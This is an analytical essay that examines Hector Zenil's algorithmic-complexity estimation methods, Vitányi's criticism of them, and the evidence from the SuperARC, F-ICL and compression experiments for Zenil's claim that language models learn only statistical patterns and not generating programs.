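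Zenil repeated the test on three American indices for 1980 to 1990. He describes the correlations as weaker and suggests that computer trading may have strengthened the signal since then, but the figures do not support this suggestion. Averaged over the five lengths in each table, the correlations for the three indices were about 0.20 in the earlier period and 0.19 in the later one. The earlier correlations were weaker at ten days, where the Dow's was 0.25, but the Dow's six-day correlation was 0.51 in the earlier decade, compared with −0.084 later.

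Zenil's evidence for an "algorithmic signature" in markets is itself a correlation, though later versions of the essay urge researchers to move away from correlation. The evidence also has a simpler explanation. Share prices rise on slightly more than half of all days, which makes long runs of 1s more common than they would be with a fair coin. Simple programs also tend to print long runs of the same symbol, so the two rankings of strings could agree even if each day's movement were a toss of a slightly biased coin. Zenil's comparison of the market with a source in which all strings are equally likely cannot rule this out. He did write that the approach was in its infancy and allowed no true conclusions yet.

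### Vitányi's criticism and Zenil's reply

Paul Vitányi, co-author of the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, criticized CTM in a short review, *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020). His main objection is that the method ignores the O(1) term in the coding theorem. The proof of the theorem uses a machine that decodes a complicated code, and describing that machine takes far more than 100 bits. CTM's estimates of K are mostly below 20 bits, so he thinks the O(1) term is probably much larger than the estimates themselves. He concludes that the method is "only suggestive" and that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

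The theorem limits the size of the error but does not make it the same for every string. Delahaye and Zenil were therefore wrong to argue that the constant is common to all the values and so should not affect their order. The error could be 2 bits for one string and 90 for another, while the four-state values of 000 and 001 differ by only 0.05 bits. In the tables, changing the machines also shifts the values by different amounts. The gap between 0 and 001 is 8.4 bits with two states and 3.5 bits with four.

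Vitányi's argument is also limited, because a large constant in a proof means only that the theorem guarantees little about short strings. The actual errors may be much smaller, and Zenil relies on this in his reply. He grants that CTM assumes a constant too small to change the ranking and that he has not proved this, but he treats the assumption as something to test by experiment.

His best evidence is that Turing machines, cellular automata and Post tag systems (which compute by deleting and adding symbols at the ends of a string) rank short strings in similar ways. The rankings agree most closely on the most frequent strings, which is useful support, but almost anyone would call those strings simple. They agree less on the rarer strings, where CTM would have the most to add. Zenil and colleagues give 001010110101 as a string that looks random but that many small machines print. A case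 like this is convincing only if different types of machine agree on it.

Zenil also shows that strings with higher CTM values need machines with more instructions. This supports the link between frequency and program length, but both measurements use the same type of machine, so it does not show how much CTM values depend on the type chosen.

Vitányi and Zenil also disagree about what real data are like. Vitányi defends ordinary compressors by assuming that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as pi, and mainly have regularities that a good compressor can find. Zenil replies that this assumption gives up the main advantage of algorithmic complexity over entropy. He adds that compressors also have an unknown constant, and that they sort all 12-bit strings into only two to four groups, while CTM sorts them into 36. He is right that compressors are no use for strings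 this short. But CTM's finer ranking is not necessarily more accurate, and at this length there is no independent value of K to check it against.

Vitányi prefers methods that come with proofs. One of them takes a string and quickly produces a short list of programs, at least one of which is guaranteed to be almost as short as possible. Zenil answered that nobody had yet put it into practice, and that a usable version might need precomputed tables like his own.

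## How does the essay lead to Zenil's criticism of language models, and does the evidence support it?

Zenil's criticism of language models extends the essay's contrast between entropy and algorithmic complexity. He argues that a language model learns which symbols tend to follow which, and so picks up statistical patterns without finding the short programs that generate the data. This conclusion does not follow, because a system trained on statistics may still learn a rule, and only experiments can show whether it does. Zenil's own experiments support a weaker claim than the one he makes.

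### From entropy to deep learning

The essay does not mention neural networks, but Zenil criticized them soon afterwards. In *Algorithmic Causal Deconvolution of Intertwined Data and Networks by Generating Mechanism* (2018), Zenil, Kiani and colleagues refer to "major limitations of current machine and deep learning paradigms" and complain that such methods group data by shared statistical features and assume that similar things have a common origin. Their alternative cuts the data into pieces and uses estimated program lengths to decide which pieces came from the same mechanism. They also object that a compressed file is not a model, because nobody can run it for longer to get a prediction.

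Zenil makes the link to big data explicit on his undated web page, where he writes that tools based on statistical machine learning and entropy are "more likely to produce false models from spurious correlations". In *Causal disentanglement is the next frontier in AI* (2019), a press release from the Saudi university KAUST, he said that deep learning could not yet handle concepts such as cause and effect. He offered his technique to supplement machine learning rather than replace it.

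Others made similar complaints at the time. Pearl (2018) wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* that learning systems worked almost entirely in a "model-free mode" and could not reason about interventions. Pearl proposed a causal model of the world as the remedy, whereas Zenil proposed searching for short programs, which has the problems with interventions described earlier.

By 2025, Zenil was directing his criticism at chatbots. In King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that advanced chatbots can fail at basic abstraction and prediction, and that we should separate intelligence from human language. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, commented that the results fitted what he had argued for years. A talk on the same test was titled *Why LLMs Can't Escape the Pattern-Matching Prison if They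 Don't Learn Recursive Compression*.

The preference for programs over statistics came from the essay. Zenil had since added a theory of intelligence, in which understanding data means compressing it into a program that can also predict what comes next. He had also called for "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as programs, equations or logical rules.

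### The SuperARC test

The test is *SuperARC* (2026), which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, with Zenil as senior author, gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They sorted the correct answers into three types. A copy just prints the sequence. An index listing says where the 1s are, so for 0100010 it would give positions 2 and 6. Anything else that works counts as a real formula. The score is

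φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of real formulas, index listings and copies. Each δ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the formulas get simpler relative to the sequences. To calculate it, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues divide the sequence's BDM by the formula's, after adjusting both for size, and take the hyperbolic tangent of the ratio. A copy that is as complex as the original has a ratio of 1 and a weight of 0.762, so a model that copies every sequence scores 0.762/100, or about 0.008.

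| Model | Real formulas | Index listings | Copies | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM/BDM | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

ChatGPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence and had the highest score of the language models, 0.042. Claude 3.5 got 80 sequences wrong but scored almost as high, because each of its six real formulas counted ten times as much as an answer that only listed the sequence.

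The strangest result is that 15 of the 28 language models, including the newest, got every answer wrong, although a plain copy would have counted as correct. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at "fundamental algorithmic reasoning" while improving on other tests. But it is hard to believe that ChatGPT-5.2 could not copy a short string of 0s and 1s when ChatGPT-4o-Mini did so 100 times out of 100. It seems more likely that the newer models attempted real formulas and made small mistakes, or wrote them in a form that the marking rejected.

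The test conditions make slips more likely. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used the simplest prompt they could and gave no worked examples. They describe the models as using ordinary token-by-token generation, which suggests that the models could not run a formula to check it. In a separate programming task, the prompt told the model to write code "With no additional explanations or comments or notes", which discourages visible working. To check that the scores were stable, they repeatedly drew random samples from the 100 sequences. This can't reveal a fault in the prompt or the marking, because if all the answers are wrong, every sample of them will be too. Reading some of the rejected answers would be a better check.

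Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues did not measure the perfect score they give CTM/BDM. They write that the method "would achieve" it and that it excels "by design". BDM also supplies the measure of simplicity in the score, so the method is scored partly with its own measure. For short strings, CTM can look up a machine that prints the string, because its lookup table was built by running such machines. They also write that algorithmic information theory can accurately predict a sequence "regardless of the string's complexity". This contradicts the theory, since no method can predict the next toss of a fair coin better than half the time.

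They call the combination of CTM and BDM "the purest form of neurosymbolic computation", although it contains no neural network. They argue that BDM handles long-range patterns with Shannon entropy, which they consider not fundamentally different from what a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) does. But BDM only counts repeated blocks, while a transformer uses data to learn which earlier symbols matter.

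Another experiment did compare predictions, using three time-series forecasting models. On patterned binary strings, Lag-Llama predicted the last digit correctly 70% of the time, and the other two barely reached 50%. Here too, the strings were selected using CTM and BDM, which also served as the "gold standard".

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tried 90 sequences of whole numbers, on which the models did much better. They left these out of the main ranking because they think the models had memorised well-known sequences. That is a reasonable worry about the primes or the Fibonacci numbers, but the models may also have done better because whole numbers carry more information per term. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 clearly suggests the squares, while five binary digits fit many rules equally well. Testing the models on whole-number sequences from newly invented rules would have separated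 memory from rule-finding better than leaving out the whole category.

### Comparing models with an exact answer

Ozelim and Zenil (2026) designed a better test, called F-ICL, in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They defined a programming language, F, with five instructions: move left, move right, flip a bit, start a loop and end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight.

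In one type of task, the model receives inputs and outputs from a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it receives an output one bit at a time and predicts whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end. The ideal predictor discards every program that is inconsistent with the evidence and adds up the weights of the rest. If two programs remain and one has a description two bits shorter, that program has four times the weight, so its prediction has a probability of 80%.

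The score compares the model's probabilities with these ideal ones. A perfect match scores 1, and the worst possible predictor scores 0. A baseline that picks 0, 1 or "end" at random with equal probability scores exactly ½. Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 model configurations, and the best answered 92% of queries correctly. Yet of the 46 models whose probabilities they could read, 45 scored below ½. One version of GPT-5.6 got 86% of its answers right but scored only 0.33.

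Ozelim and Zenil caution that a gap "cannot be read as irrationality", because the prompt says that a fixed program produced the data but does not describe F or say that shorter programs are more likely. A model that assumes a different kind of program will therefore give different probabilities. The random-keystroke baseline also has an advantage because, like the reference, it favours short outputs.

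The reference also did not account for the selection of continuation tasks, whose outputs were all at least three bits long. At one early position, where no output could end, it assigned an average probability of 82% to the output ending. The reference therefore predicted the actual symbols worse than random keystrokes did, with an average loss of 2.65 bits against 1.59, and 39 of 80 model configurations did better than it. When Ozelim and Zenil ignored endings and scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of the 80 were still farther from the reference than the baseline was, but the gap was about a third as large.

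The models' mistakes are more persuasive evidence of pattern matching than their distance from F. The models averaged 62% correct after eight examples, while the reference reached 98% after four, though it had an advantage because the tasks were drawn from its own programs. About 41% of the models' wrong answers were exact copies of an output in the examples. The models also lost about one correct answer for every two they gained, even though the new examples never contradicted the old ones. The reference lost about one for every nine it gained, and always recovered.

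Larger models answered more accurately, but Ozelim and Zenil found no clear link between model size and closeness to F. With 32 models of known size, they could rule out a strong link but not a moderate one. A model also doesn't need to rank all the wrong rules as F does to find the right one. The 92% accuracy is evidence that some models often find a rule that works, even if inefficiently.

### Language models as compressors

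Any system that predicts symbols can also compress them. If it gives the next symbol a probability p, a suitable code can store it in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits and one with 10% takes 3.32 bits. Training a language model minimises the number of bits needed, so it also makes the model a better compressor. Some researchers go further and argue that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal form of prediction, which weights every program by its length.

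In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reply that the training objective only rewards a match with the training data and does not weigh programs. This is correct about the objective, but it doesn't show what a trained network does. They accept that a network could learn a limited version of Solomonoff induction internally.

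They tested whether models do this by giving 26 of them digit sequences from a set of 177,591 simple rules. They compared each model with a standard code that predicts from symbol counts alone. A predictor that mixes many hypotheses and gives this code a weight of 10% can't fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. After 24 symbols, every model had fallen further behind than that on its worst sequence, by 4.5 to 128 bits.

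However, the limit depends on the 10% weight. A mixture that gave the code a weight of 1% could fall 6.64 bits behind. On longer sequences, the gaps of three models levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits, which Zenil and colleagues acknowledge would fit a mixture with a smaller weight. The gaps of three other models kept growing, which is better evidence for the view of Zenil and colleagues.

### Neural networks' preference for simple functions

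Research on neural networks also weakens the contrast between statistics and programs. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises experiments in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave networks random weights and looked at which functions they computed from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and almost all of them are complicated, but the random networks tended to produce simple ones. This is much like CTM, in which random small machines produce simple strings most often. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues argue that networks have a built-in preference of this kind.

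*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that a preference for simple functions helps only if such functions describe the data, and probably hurts when the data are more random. The same is true of Zenil's methods.

Zenil could answer that "simple" here may mean only statistically simple, a point he and his colleagues make about ordinary compressors. An earlier paper by Mingard describes the preference as one for functions with low entropy. The experiments therefore show that a network can favour simple explanations even though nobody wrote that preference into its training objective, but they don't show that networks estimate algorithmic complexity.

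### Self-improvement, and a more cautious Zenil

The 2026 paper by Zenil and colleagues is also about whether language models can improve themselves. Suppose a model produces text with distribution Q, and its successor, with distribution R, trains only on that text. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the text and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. Only the second term depends on the successor, and it is smallest when R equals Q. The best possible successor is an exact copy, so improvement needs some outside test of what is better. Zenil and colleagues accept that the rules of chess, a proof checker or a timed run of a program can provide one, even if the model generates all its own training data.

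They illustrate this with 48 hidden rules that generate binary sequences. A system that started with eight bits and kept adding its own predictions was still only 54% accurate after 14 rounds. Systems that received one true bit per round reached 99% or 100%. This result is almost inevitable, because the first system got no new information while the others got 14 more bits of the answer.

Another of their experiments goes against the essay. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. Methods that searched a list of 11,250 rules did better than a small transformer, which was 54% accurate. The best average accuracy, 75%, came from giving equal weight to every rule that fitted the first 16 bits. Giving more weight to shorter programs reduced accuracy to 65%, and using BDM reduced it to 64%. BDM did identify the exact rule more often than equal weighting, in 27%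 of cases against 17%. For prediction, though, having the right rule in the list helped most.

The paper is also much more cautious about causation than the essay. Zenil and colleagues write that the issue is "not correlation versus causation as a slogan" and that none of their methods is "a causal oracle". They add that CTM may favour a short but wrong explanation, and that matching observations does not by itself identify a cause. They thus concede most of the interventionist objection to the essay.

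### What would count against the criticism?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that language models only produce or retrieve models for sequences found in their training data. They draw a general conclusion about abstraction from this narrower claim about sequences. Retrieval alone cannot explain how a system works out the rules of an unfamiliar environment or proves a previously unproved theorem.

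Zenil replies that developers are adding symbolic methods, often without acknowledging it. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues say that Fable (Anthropic's model) and Astra are "no longer purely statistical LLMs". This is partly right, since a model that can run code or use a proof checker gets the kind of outside test they ask for. But the examples in *SuperARC* also include longer context windows, which only let a model read more text at once.

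The broader problem is that Zenil and colleagues define "symbolic model synthesis" by what a system does, so a neural network that builds and tests explicit models counts. They can therefore attribute a network's failures to the limits of statistics and its successes to its having become partly symbolic. They do describe a possible counterexample, which is a system that keeps making verified discoveries in changing fields even though it only imitates its data, has no outside test and cannot build mechanisms. But if such a system appeared, someone could always say that it must be building mechanisms internally.

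A useful test would have to fix the definition in advance. Zenil and colleagues suggest part of such a test, which is to compare sequences that have similar entropy and compress about equally well with ordinary compressors, but differ in the length of the programs that generate them. A researcher could make such sequences from newly invented rules and give them to the same model with and without the ability to run code. If the model predicted the sequences from short programs better than the others even without running code, that would count against the claim that statistical training finds only statistical patterns. If it did so only when it could write programs and check their output, Zenil would have good evidence that the symbolic tools were responsible for the better predictions.
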